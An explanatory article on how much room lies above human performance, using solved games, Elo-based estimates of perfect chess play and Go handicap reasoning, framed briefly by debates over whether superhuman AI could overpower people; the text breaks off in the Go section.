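# How much room there is above human intelligence: perfect play in bounded problems and performance in open-ended ones

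## What headroom means and why the kind of problem matters

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. The word comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). A machine more intelligent than any person would gain little from its intelligence if people already work close to the limit of most tasks, but it might gain a great deal if they fall far short. Board games supply the most exact evidence, since their rules define a perfect result and computer programs overtook the best players years ago. Science, engineering and business matter far more, but nobody knows what a perfect result would look like in those fields.

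Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, treated headroom as one of several gaps in the argument that AI systems more capable than people would overpower humanity. She pointed out that a machine can vastly surpass people at a task only if the task leaves room above human performance. She also sketched a world in which that room is small. In that world, advertisements improve, but people soon get better at resisting them. Virtual prosecutors face virtual defence attorneys, and trials come out as before. Science has a short golden age and then slows down again, except where thinking was the main bottleneck.

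*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) takes the opposite view. It argues that unless the gap between human-level AI and the best feasible AI is quite small, the economic value of the best feasible AI should be at least on the scale of the global labour market. Neither source offers much measurement. Grace called the amount of headroom an open question as far as she knew, and AI Impacts had not seen a careful accounting of it. The two sources share a publisher, so their agreement on this point is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

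### Ceilings, bounded problems and open-ended problems

A ceiling is the best result that a task allows any player or solver. In a bounded problem, the rules fix a best possible result, whether or not anyone can find it. Chess is bounded, and so is finding the shortest route for a parcel through a given road network. An open-ended problem has no known best result, or belongs to a field in which people can always pose a harder problem. Mathematics is open-ended in the second way, because a proof can settle one conjecture completely but there will be another after it. Engineering mixes the two kinds. Physics caps the energy that anyone can take out of a fuel, and Grace counts extracting calories from fuel among the tasks at which people come close to the best possible result. Engineers have no comparable cap for how good an aircraft could be.

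A program is "superhuman" at a task if it is better than the best humans, even if it is not perfect. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) listed programs of superhuman strength for chess, checkers, Othello and Scrabble, and added that none of them was perfect. The size of a program's lead over people therefore doesn't determine how much it can still improve.

Human performance, the lower end of the distance, also needs careful definition. Grace asks about the limits of humans "or technologically aided humans", and the two can differ a lot. A grandmaster who may consult a chess program plays far closer to perfection than the same grandmaster alone. In open-ended work, the best human performance often comes from a group. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as exceptional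 as John von Neumann among them. A machine would have plenty of room to improve on von Neumann, and one somewhat better than him might still be far less capable than the project as a whole.

### Finding the value of a position

The game-theoretic value of a game is whether it ends in a win, a loss or a draw when both sides play perfectly. Working backwards from the end of the game gives this value. In a nearly finished game of tic-tac-toe, for example, three squares remain, numbered 7, 8 and 9, and X moves next.

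```
 X | O | X
---+---+---
 O | O | X
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

If X takes 9, X completes the right-hand column and wins at once.

If X takes 8, O can take 7 or 9. If O takes 7, X can complete the column at 9. If O takes 9, that blocks the column, and X fills the last square for a draw. O prefers a draw to a loss, so taking 8 is worth a draw.

If X takes 7, O can win by taking 8, which completes the middle column. O's other reply would only draw, so O's best reply is 8, and the move to 7 counts as a loss for X.

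Taking 9 therefore gives X a win, taking 8 a draw and taking 7 a loss, so the value of the position is a win for X. Perfect play means never choosing a move that worsens that value. Repeating the procedure from every finished board back to the empty one shows that tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play. As AI Impacts notes, people can play it perfectly, so there is no headroom in the quality of play.

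The same reasoning applies to any two-player game that must end, has no hidden information and involves no chance. Each such game has a definite value, but the proof that the value exists does not provide the means to compute it.

### Games with a ceiling that nobody can compute

Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or holding an X or an O, so it has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began computing in 1989, stopped in the late 1990s because the problem was still too hard, and restarted in 2001 with better machines. In 2007 the team announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

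Schaeffer and colleagues worked on checkers from both ends of the game. Their programs computed the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the start until each line of play that mattered reached this database. Alpha–beta search keeps the forward part manageable. Once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it skips the opponent's other replies to that move. With *b* possible moves in each position and a search *d* moves deep, a full search covers about *b*^*d* positions, and alpha–beta in the best case covers about *b*^(*d*/2). Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that alpha–beta alone, even on assumptions they called unreasonably optimistic, would have to examine some 10²¹ positions, more than a lifetime's work on the computers of the day. With the database, they needed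 roughly 10¹⁴.

Their result also allows a rare comparison between a human player and perfect play. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues consider the greatest checkers player ever, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. A perfect player would have lost none, so measured by losses, Tinsley had almost no headroom. But counting losses leaves out mistakes his opponents failed to exploit and wins he may have missed.

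Researchers distinguish three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play from the starting position but gives no strategy. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures that result from the start of the game. A strong solution covers every position that can arise, including those that only bad play would reach. The checkers solution is weak. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution for Othello, a disc-flipping game with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa used a modified version of an existing program, Edax, to work out about 1.5 billion positions with 36 squares still empty, which required examining some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. His result was a draw, as it was for checkers.

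The blog post *Othello. Solved* (2023) welcomed the Othello result but warned that nobody had yet verified or refereed it independently. The Information Processing Society of Japan repeated the caution the following March in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024). In a 2023 forum thread, *Othello is solved (weakly)*, one participant wondered whether Takizawa's changes to Edax had left the search exact. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, then read the altered code and approved it, explaining that the change affects the shallow preliminary searches but not the final search that settles the value. His review answers that specific doubt but doesn't repeat the proof, and Takizawa published his code and data so that others could try to do so.

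| Game | Positions | State of knowledge | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | at most 19,683 | strong solution | draw |
| Connect Four | about 10¹⁴ | strong solution | first player wins |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10²⁰ | weak solution, 2007 | draw |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | weak solution claimed, 2023 | draw |
| Chess | about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | complete tables for up to seven pieces only | unknown |

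Chess is also finite and bounded, but its value remains unknown. Suppose that it has only 10⁴⁰ positions, the low end of Schaeffer and colleagues' range, and that a proof required searching the same tiny fraction of them as Takizawa searched in Othello. By this rough estimate, a computer that examined a trillion positions a second would take nearly fifty billion years. Takizawa speculates that chess might still be the next great game to be solved, though he thinks it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

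The difficulty of solving a game depends on more than its number of positions. Mhalla and Prost (2013), in *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*, proved that a version of chess on a five-by-five board is a draw. They put its search space in the same order of magnitude as that of checkers, yet they did most of the work on ordinary laptops and produced a proof short enough for a person to check. One reason is that pawns promote quickly on a small board, which leads to fast checkmates and lets the search discard many lines. They also found that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than human players that they had adapted for the work, misjudged some positions even on this small board.

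### Measuring strength without knowing the ceiling

Where nobody can compute perfect play, players compare themselves with one another. The usual scale is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Here *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's. If a player rated 1,800 meets one rated 1,600, *d* is −200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and the first player's expected score is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws, so over a hundred games this could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. If the player rated 1,600 faces an opponent rated 2,400, *d* is 800, 10² is 100, and the expected score is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games.

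The formula doesn't include the game's ceiling. A gap of 200 points predicts the same score between two beginners as between two champions, even if both beginners blunder on every other move. The ceiling affects ratings only through game results. Two people who play tic-tac-toe perfectly draw every game, so each scores ½ and the formula gives them equal ratings. No newcomer, however intelligent, can overtake them by beating them. In chess, likewise, any estimate of a perfect player's rating has to rest on how often the strongest opponents would still make mistakes.

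### Which tasks have room

Outside games, the best available guide to headroom is to sort tasks by plausible reasons for having much or little of it. Grace gives three reasons to expect little. First, people may know what the best performance looks like and be able to get close to it, as with a game as simple as tic-tac-toe or with solving a Rubik's cube reliably. Second, they may already have most of the value on offer. Grace supposes that forks are about 95% as good as they can be, so a designer who worked twice as fast could not make them twice as valuable. Third, a task may be so complex that improvement soon becomes intractable, as with some hard computational problems and with chaotic systems such as the weather.

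Her reasons to expect a lot of headroom are more varied. One is competition. When success depends on beating an opponent, further improvement stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps improving too. Another is speed, in tasks where doing the same thing twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up most of the time. There may also be theoretical reasons to think that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen. Grace thought chess might be such a case but said she did not know. Finally, people may be using poor methods. They can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone might have predicted before calculators existed that machines would far outdo them at arithmetic. Grace suspects that much human thinking is makeshift in this way, and reports that she seems to reason about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water.

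She estimated the total as "a lot, but it isn't obvious". That caution suits the evidence, because her lists rest on examples. The 95% for forks is an illustration, and she doesn't estimate how much of the economy or of science falls under each heading. The lists also leave out tasks that nobody performs yet. Forks may be nearly as good as they can be while people could still invent a very large number of other useful things. A low ceiling on many familiar tasks is therefore weaker evidence about open-ended work than it first appears.

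Human performance on a task can also be near its ceiling in one respect and far from it in another. AI Impacts gives the example of choosing lunch from a menu, where a machine couldn't choose much better than people do but could choose faster or at lower cost.

### Good decisions, wins and gains

Much confusion about headroom comes from running together the quality of decisions, the chance of winning and the value gained.

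The quality of a decision depends only on the problem, while the chance of winning also depends on the opponent. In the tic-tac-toe position above, taking 8 turns a win into a draw and taking 7 turns it into a loss, whoever the opponent is. Suppose O chooses at random between the remaining squares. After X takes 8, O blocks half the time and blunders half the time, so X scores ¾ on average. After X takes 7, X scores ¼ on average. An inferior move can score well against a weak enough opponent, so a good record does not prove good play.

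Decision quality and results can also differ in the other direction, because flawless play need not win many games. Takizawa's Othello program will not lose, but he does not guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's blunder. His later *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) extends the guarantee to positions that arise when at least one player has made no mistake, and he has carried this out for Othello on a six-by-six board. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for an old board game that is a draw under perfect play. The program ranks drawn positions by how hard an opponent will find it to hold the draw. All the moves that keep the draw are equal in decision quality, but they differ in results, since in the standard game the program's opponents almost always made a mistake before the final phase and lost.

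Making better decisions than any human does not always increase the total value gained. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth a million pounds, each with an even chance. One buys a machine that writes better bids than any person and now wins nine times in ten. Its rival then buys the same machine, and the odds return to even. Both firms now make better decisions, but together they still gain only the million pounds, less what they spent on the machines. Grace draws the same distinction for zero-sum contests in general: AI systems can probably beat people in them, but cannot get more out of them than people ever did. Other contests can create more value. When two drug companies race to treat a disease, patients get a better drug even if one company loses the race.

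## How far the best chess players are from perfect play

Nobody can compute perfect play from the opening position of chess, so researchers estimate indirectly how far the best players are from it. Some measure how players' mistakes shrink as their ratings rise, and work out the rating at which the mistakes would disappear. Others estimate how often a very strong player would avoid losing to one who never errs. All of these estimates rely on chess programs, called engines, which also make mistakes.

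### The rating at which mistakes disappear

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, grades players by their moves instead of their results. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012), he points out that this gives a much larger sample. A professional may play only fifty games in a year, but each has about thirty important decisions, which makes about 1,500 moves to grade.

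In his method an engine, Rybka 3, assigns a value in pawns to each reasonable move in a position. A player's error is the gap between the best move's value and the value of the move played. Regan shrinks the gap when one side is already ahead, because he found that people are less sensitive to small differences there. When both values favour the same side, the scaled error is

error = |ln(1 + value of best move) − ln(1 + value of move played)|

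If the best move is worth 0.20 pawns and the player chooses one worth 0.00, the error is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. If the best move is worth 2.00 and the player chooses one worth 1.80, the raw difference is the same but the error is about 0.07. Regan leaves out the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions where one side leads by more than three pawns.

He then fitted a model of move choice to games from 2006 to 2009 by players of known rating. For each rating group, the model projects an average error on one fixed set of positions from world championship play. A straight line through the results gives what he calls an intrinsic performance rating (IPR):

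IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error

| Players' Elo rating | Projected average error | Rating given by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.0572 | 2689 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 | 2609 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 | 2509 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 | 2417 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 | 2272 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 | 2210 |

The line gives a rating of 3571 at zero error, which is why Regan puts perfect play under 3600. For a player rated 2800, the average error is (3571 − 2800) / 15413, or about 0.05, which in an even position is a twentieth of a pawn per move. That error is small, but by the Elo formula the 771-point gap means the 2800 player would score only about 1.2 points in a hundred games against a perfect player.

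Regan offered a check that doesn't use the line. Suppose a 2800 player such as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, could draw one game in fifty against any opponent. Kramnik would then score 1%. The Elo formula turns a 1% score into a gap of 798 points, so no opponent could have a rating above about 3598. That is close to 3571, but the one draw in fifty is an assumption. If Kramnik could draw only one game in five hundred, the cap would be about 4000.

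The line also extends far beyond its data, which cover players rated 2200 to 2700. It reaches zero error 871 points above the strongest group. A line through only the top two groups would reach zero error at a rating of 3800.

The method is more reliable within the range of human play, where it gives a rough history of how much the best players have improved. Regan rates the play in a four-player tournament in St Petersburg in 1896 at 2390. He rates the strongest tournaments of 1996 to 2012, taken together, at 2742, based on about 52,000 moves. On his line relating rating to average error, the best players' error fell from 0.077 to 0.054, or about 30%, in roughly a century.

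### How often a strong player survives

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took a different approach in a blog post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote it soon after the announcement in late 2017 of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Suppose a player worsens the available result in 1% of positions and makes fifty moves per game against a perfect opponent. The player then errs about once every two games, so Felten treated half the games as flawless. In those games the player does as well as a perfect player would have done with the same colour, which averages out to half the points over equal numbers of games with White and Black. Even if the player loses all the remaining games, the total score is at least 25%, which corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points. A player with a 1% error rate is therefore at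 most about 200 points below perfection.

Felten's estimate that half of games are flawless is cautious. If each move has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of fifty flawless moves is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, which raises the guaranteed score to 30% and lowers the maximum rating gap to about 145 points. This maximum grows quickly with the error rate. At 3% per move, only 22% of games are flawless, the guaranteed score falls to 11%, and the gap could be as large as 365 points.

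The weak point is the error rate. Felten needs the rate at which the player would err against a perfect opponent, but people can only observe the rate against ordinary ones. A perfect opponent could steer the game towards the kinds of position the player misjudges. The observed rate also depends on which moves an engine classifies as mistakes.

Regan proposed a similar bound in *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post on AlphaZero. He postulated that the best engines would score at least 10 to 15% against any strategy if they varied their moves slightly so that nobody could prepare a trap. Stockfish was then rated 3226 in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a contest between programs. Based on that rating, a score of 15% puts the ceiling at about 3530 and a score of 10% at about 3610. He also expressed the requirement as drawing two or three games in twenty, but that is a score of only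 5 to 7.5%, which would raise the ceiling to between about 3660 and 3740.

In seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he uses a stricter condition, calling a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks the best current programs plausibly meet this condition at a slow time limit, again with a little randomness. If Stockfish 17 does, no player can be rated above the 3800s. He treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for the rating of perfect play.

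### The forecast that engines would level off

Felten combined his argument with Regan's estimate of about 3600 for perfect play to predict that engine ratings would flatten within a few years. He put Stockfish at around 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, and noted that engine ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, which left room for a couple of years of growth.

The chess engine Stockfish has kept improving. Its developers described version 11 as 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. They have since claimed gains of up to 50 points for version 16, up to 46 each for versions 17 and 18, and up to 44 for version 19, each measured against the version before. They report that version 19, which was new in September 2026, wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses against version 18.

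Rating lists show a similar rise. The volunteer testing group CCRL rated the top engines above 3400 in late 2017, and rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games in May 2026 (CCRL, 2026). The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different time limits and hardware, but it suggests growth of somewhat under 50 points a year, close to the pace that Felten expected would end.

These gains also cast doubt on Regan's postulate from 2017. He said that a program scoring over 90% against a slightly randomised Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat, would refute it. A 90% score needs a lead of 382 points. The gains above add up to 336, but they leave out versions 12 to 15, the period in which Stockfish adopted neural-network evaluation. Gains between neighbouring versions may not add up in a direct match, so the total doesn't show whether a newer version would score 90%. Still,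 a ceiling of 3600 now looks too low on the scales that testers use. Regan's own upper figure has risen along with the engines, as any estimate that adds a few hundred points to the best engine's rating will while engines keep improving.

### Estimates of 4,000 and above

Frederic Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, predicts in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no human or machine will ever pass an Elo rating of 4000. He argues that chess is a draw with correct play, so a sufficiently strong player can always hold the draw, and extra strength wins no more points. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is. Much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions, but the 4000 figure is his own estimate. A reader replied with a lower estimate of 3700 to 3800, extrapolated from how draws between engines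 increased with rating and thinking time.

Other extrapolations put perfect play at much higher ratings. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the draw rates of people and engines, and it reaches 100% draws at a rating of about 5,200. By this estimate, two players below that level would still sometimes beat each other, which perfect players could not do if chess is a draw.

A third approach extrapolates from search depth. In 2013, Ferreira had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at search depths of 6 to 20 plies, a ply being one move by one side. Each extra ply added about 66 rating points, and a comparison with grandmasters put the 20-ply version at 2894. A forty-move game lasts 80 plies, so searching to the end would take 60 more. If each of those also added 66.3 points, the rating would be 2894 + 60 × 66.3, or about 6,900. But games between computers average 64 moves,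 or 128 plies, and the same calculation for that length gives about 10,000.

The chance that a random player draws against a perfect one also sets an upper bound on the Elo rating of perfect play. A player choosing at random among about 35 legal moves has at least a (1/35)⁴⁰ chance of finding a good enough move forty times in a row, which the Elo formula converts into a ceiling of roughly 25,000. A player choosing at random among three sensible moves, one of them always good enough, would draw more often. If that player is no stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whose peak of 2882 is the highest human rating on record, the ceiling falls to about 10,600, or to about 15,200 if games last 64 moves. These bounds are too loose to tell us much about chess.

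The next table converts the main estimates into the score that Carlsen at his peak could expect against a perfect player.

| Basis of the estimate | Rating of perfect play | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Regan: average error falls to zero | 3571 | 19 points in 1,000 games |
| University at Buffalo: Stockfish 17 plus about 200 | at most the 3800s | 5 points in 1,000 games, at 3800 |
| Friedel: chess is a draw | 4000 | under 2 points in 1,000 games |
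| Draw rates reach 100% | about 5,200 | about 1 point in 770,000 games |
| Search reaches the end of a forty-move game | about 6,900 | about 1 point in 9 billion games |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from extrapolation. Ferreira's data covered 15 search depths, and the estimate of 6,900 extrapolates another 60. The gain per ply cannot stay constant all the way to perfect play, because a perfect player gains nothing by searching deeper. Similarly, the draw rate can approach 100% without rising in a straight line. Regan reports that his regressions fit human data extremely well, but this cannot show that the relationship stays linear for players far better than any human.

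The estimates also depend on the engine used to judge the moves. The University at Buffalo notes include several attempts to estimate the rating of perfect play from newer games, and the results vary widely. A straight line fitted to average errors from the second half of 2024 reaches zero error at a rating of 3193, well below the ratings engines already have. A curve fitted to games from January 2025 gives about 3500. When Regan uses the share of moves that match the engine's first choice, a 100% match corresponds to a rating above 5000. But at his search depths, two strong engines choose the same move in only about 75% of positions, so there is no reason to expect a perfect player to match one of them every time. A 75% match corresponds to a rating between 3500 and 4000.

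Regan attributes the scatter largely to the engine that grades the moves. In the time he allows it, the engine plays at a strength of about 3100 to 3200, and he considers measurements above 3100 mostly noise. When a player finds a better move than the engine does, the method counts it as a mistake, and when both miss the best move, it counts none. A player could therefore score zero error without playing perfectly. Regan says the method is still precise enough to tell human play from computer play in most cases.

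Elo ratings are also hard to compare across lists, because they measure differences within a pool of players and each pool sets its own zero. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, but 3829 in Chess324, another variant with shuffled starting positions. Sixteen engines are above 4000 on the Fischer Random list. These ratings don't disprove Friedel's claim about standard chess, but a ceiling of 4000 means little unless the rating list is specified. Even in standard chess, the CCRL and TCEC ratings for the same engines differed by around 200 points in 2017. Top engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, so the link between those ratings and Carlsen's 2882 is weak.

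Draws compress the scale further. If one player wins two games out of a hundred and draws the rest, the score is 51% and the rating gap is only 7 points, even though the weaker player never wins. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, recommends basing ratings on wins and losses alone for some purposes, because the gains they show don't shrink as engines get more time. Regan compares chess with shogi, or Japanese chess. In shogi, AlphaZero's rating approached 4500, while the best human rating was 2703. In chess its lead was under 700 points, and he attributes the difference to the large number of draws.

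Finally, the estimates don't all assume the same kind of perfect player. A perfect chess player might, like Takizawa's Othello program, never lose a drawn position but let strong engines draw easily, which would give it a modest rating.

### Engines against known answers

Perfect play is known exactly for chess positions with up to seven pieces. Complete tables, called tablebases, cover these positions, and some of the wins in them take more than 500 moves. In 2017, Regan suggested testing AlphaZero on tablebase positions.

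Researchers at the University of Alberta ran a test of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) covers endings with three and four pieces. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues) also describes a harder ending with five pieces, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The researchers counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example by turning a win into a draw, so they did not penalize slow wins.

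Leela has a neural network that proposes moves and a search that checks them by exploring continuations. Researchers tested a strong network, rated 3062 when it used search, and a weak one rated 1717. Even the weak network made only a few mistakes in three-piece endings without searching. With four pieces, the strong network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than the weak one, and search removed most, but not all, of the remaining mistakes. The five-piece test used about 830,000 positions, and draws were much harder for the program to play correctly than wins.

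Even a small search eliminated the mistakes in positions where the consequences of a wrong move appeared within about 35 steps. The search could still fail when the consequences appeared later. In one such position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network favored the drawing move, and the search switched to a winning move only after 12,000 simulated continuations. Haque and colleagues conclude that programs of this type are not close to perfect play.

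The mistakes prove that the engine is imperfect, since a perfect player would make none, but they don't yield a rating. The test used a network from 2021, one graphics card and small searches. Its positions came from the tables, whereas real games may rarely reach the difficult ones, and an engine in a tournament can often look up the answer. On the other hand, a position with five pieces is far simpler than one with twenty, where nobody can check the engines' answers.

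People can sometimes see an engine's mistake for themselves. In a fortress, the side with less material can hold a draw because the opponent cannot break through its setup. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents one in which White's extra pieces can accomplish nothing while Black moves the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the draw that the rules impose after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the essay, Leela does no better.

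Wrongly evaluating a fortress does no harm if the fortress is already on the board, because White loses nothing by trying to win. It does harm earlier, when an engine heads for a fortress and passes up a real win. The essay's author recalls a puzzle in which the engine's recommended line led to such a draw. According to a comment on the essay, the weakness has lasted because developers accept changes to Stockfish based on its results in games against itself, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify more complicated code.

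### What draws reveal

If chess is a draw with perfect play, games between better players should be drawn more often, and they are. The Spectator (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches, and attributes the change to fewer mistakes. Engines would draw even more often against each other, but the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) chooses starting positions that make draws less likely.

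Engines still beat each other. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a January 2026 test in which a new version of Stockfish played 27,000 fast games. It won 33%, drew 62% and lost 5%, including 256 losses in 3,000 games against its rival Reckless. Stockfish must have made at least one mistake in each loss, unless the starting position was already lost. Testers often choose uneven openings to avoid draws, so it is unclear how many of the losses began from lost positions.

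Decisive games are rarest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games in the world championship final that ended in 2022 were draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17, and only 4 of the 120 games that didn't involve him had a winner. For the next final, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins, all ten of them the result of one player's death during the event. Ten players shared the title. In the final after that, 54% of the games had finished when *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) was written, and all of those were draws.

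These results have led players to consider changing the rules. In *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, Kaan lists proposals such as a penalty for repeating positions and three-quarters of a point for stalemating the opponent. Kaufman replied that even if decisive games became ten times as common, they might still be a tiny share of games at this level.

Without the games of the player who lost 13, the 2022 final had 4 decisive games in 120, or 4 losses in 240 individual performances. If the other 236 performances were flawless, then by Felten's argument a typical finalist would score at least 49% against a perfect player and would be about 6 rating points below perfection.

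That figure is almost certainly too small. A decisive game reveals only a mistake that the opponent exploited, and opponents who consult similar engines are likely to overlook the same things. The calculation also assumes that perfect play leads to a draw. If White can force a win, every drawn game contains at least one mistake, including all 126 draws in the later final. One reader of *Truth From Zero?* similarly argued that if White had a forced win with only one correct move at each turn, it would be hard to believe that current engines often played a whole game perfectly, given how often they disagree about the best move.

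### The gap for people

Engines rated around 3700 are more than 800 points above Carlsen's record, and perfect play cannot be worse than theirs. This gap is the firmest figure for the room above human play because it doesn't depend on knowing how strong perfect play is. It means the best human player in history would score less than one point in a hundred games against these engines. The exact gap is uncertain because people and engines are rated in different pools, but no plausible correction would eliminate it. The room above the engines is much less certain, though the higher estimates give little reason to think it is thousands of points.

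The human shortfall looks smaller when measured move by move. On Regan's line, a rating of 2882 corresponds to an average error of about 0.045 pawns per move, or roughly 1.3 pawns over thirty important decisions in an even game. According to Kaufman, an advantage of 1.00 on Stockfish's scale means a 50% chance of winning. The two engines' scales are not identical, but the comparison explains how someone can play nearly every move well and still have almost no chance against an opponent who makes no errors.

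An engine's help closes most of this gap. Jon Edwards, who won the 2022 correspondence final, believes that people still contributed something. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he writes that his new opening ideas and long-term manoeuvres were his own and that computers only checked them. He finds engines weakest at long-term planning in fixed structures, which fits the evidence from fortresses. But no game in a correspondence final since his victory has been won because of the position on the board, so any remaining advantage from human planning has not shown up in the results.

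## How far the best Go players are from perfect play

Go allows a finer measurement of the distance to perfect play than chess does. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. A chess game has only three possible results, but a Go game ends with a margin in points, which distinguishes a narrow loss from a heavy one. The weaker player can also start with extra stones, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap between the players.

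Nobody can compute perfect play on the full board of 361 points. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), researchers solved the five-by-five board in 2003 and later most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, though the public material is not enough to reproduce the published values for empty boards. Estimates for the full board therefore come from handicap games between people and engines, and from endgame positions simple enough to solve exactly.

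### Points and handicap stones

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives extra points called komi. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Frank Lantz in *go lives*, puts fair komi at about 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws.

In a two-stone handicap game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White receives little or no komi. Morse estimates this head start at about 18 points and a single stone at about 14. The second stone gives Black an extra move, and the missing komi is worth about another half a move. One and a half moves at 14 points each would be 21 points rather than 18, so these conversions are approximate. Players can make smaller adjustments by changing the komi. Morse takes 35 extra points when he practises against KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu and widely regarded as the strongest Go engine.

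A margin in points measures strength only if the winner tries to increase it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves by their estimated chance of winning, so it could give up points when it was ahead. KataGo also estimates the final score and uses that estimate to choose moves. *PGD* (2022), which describes a collection of 98,043 professional games, recommends KataGo for grading human play partly because it estimates the score. In a close game, the estimated chance of winning swings dramatically, so on its own it is an unsteady measure of a player's mistakes.

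The same gap in skill can look small in handicap stones and very large in Elo. Suppose a perfect player gains at least two points on an engine in every even game and always wins as a result. The Elo formula then sets no limit on the rating gap, although two points are worth only about a seventh of a stone. In chess, the engine might still draw after an equally small mistake. A participant in the forum thread *Human level far below the optimum* made the same point, imagining a player more than 1,000 Elo points below perfection who was still too strong to receive a one-stone handicap.

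### What players guessed before AlphaGo

Go players used to describe how far top professionals were from perfect play by asking how many handicap stones they would need against God. The surviving answers are second-hand. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, which says that most estimates put God three ranks, or roughly three stones, above the best professionals. The book adds that an unnamed professional reportedly would not bet his life on a game against God with fewer than four stones. In the later forum thread, hyperpape recalls an anecdote about a top professional who thought he could play God with three. Another participant believed that this was Otake Hideo, but wrote only that he "allegedly" said it.

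BobMyers also estimated the figure. He assumed that in half of all games, commentators later find a move that would have won the game for a given player. That player would have won half of those games anyway, so finding the move every time would raise the player's winning rate from 50% to 75%. If a one-stone advantage in strength wins 67% of even games and a two-stone advantage wins 83%, then 75% corresponds to an advantage of about a stone and a half. He then supposed that God's advantage over professionals is three times as large, which gives 4.5 stones.

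The factor of three is a guess, and another participant disputed the first step. He had watched professional commentary on Japanese television for a year and a half, and he doubted that analysts find a clear win in close to half of lost games. He argued that they find improvements, but that the opponent could have improved earlier too. The participants also disagreed about the value of a stone. One rating system assumed that a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games, while others in the discussion put the figure nearer 67%. A stone is worth about 275 Elo points if the rate is 83% and about 123 if it is 67%.

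### Handicap games against engines

The first famous matches had no handicap. Lee lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three of his games in 2017. These results showed that AlphaGo was stronger, but not by how many stones. Haque and colleagues report that DeepMind's later programs beat earlier AlphaGo versions overwhelmingly, but a lead over another program doesn't convert directly into stones against a person.

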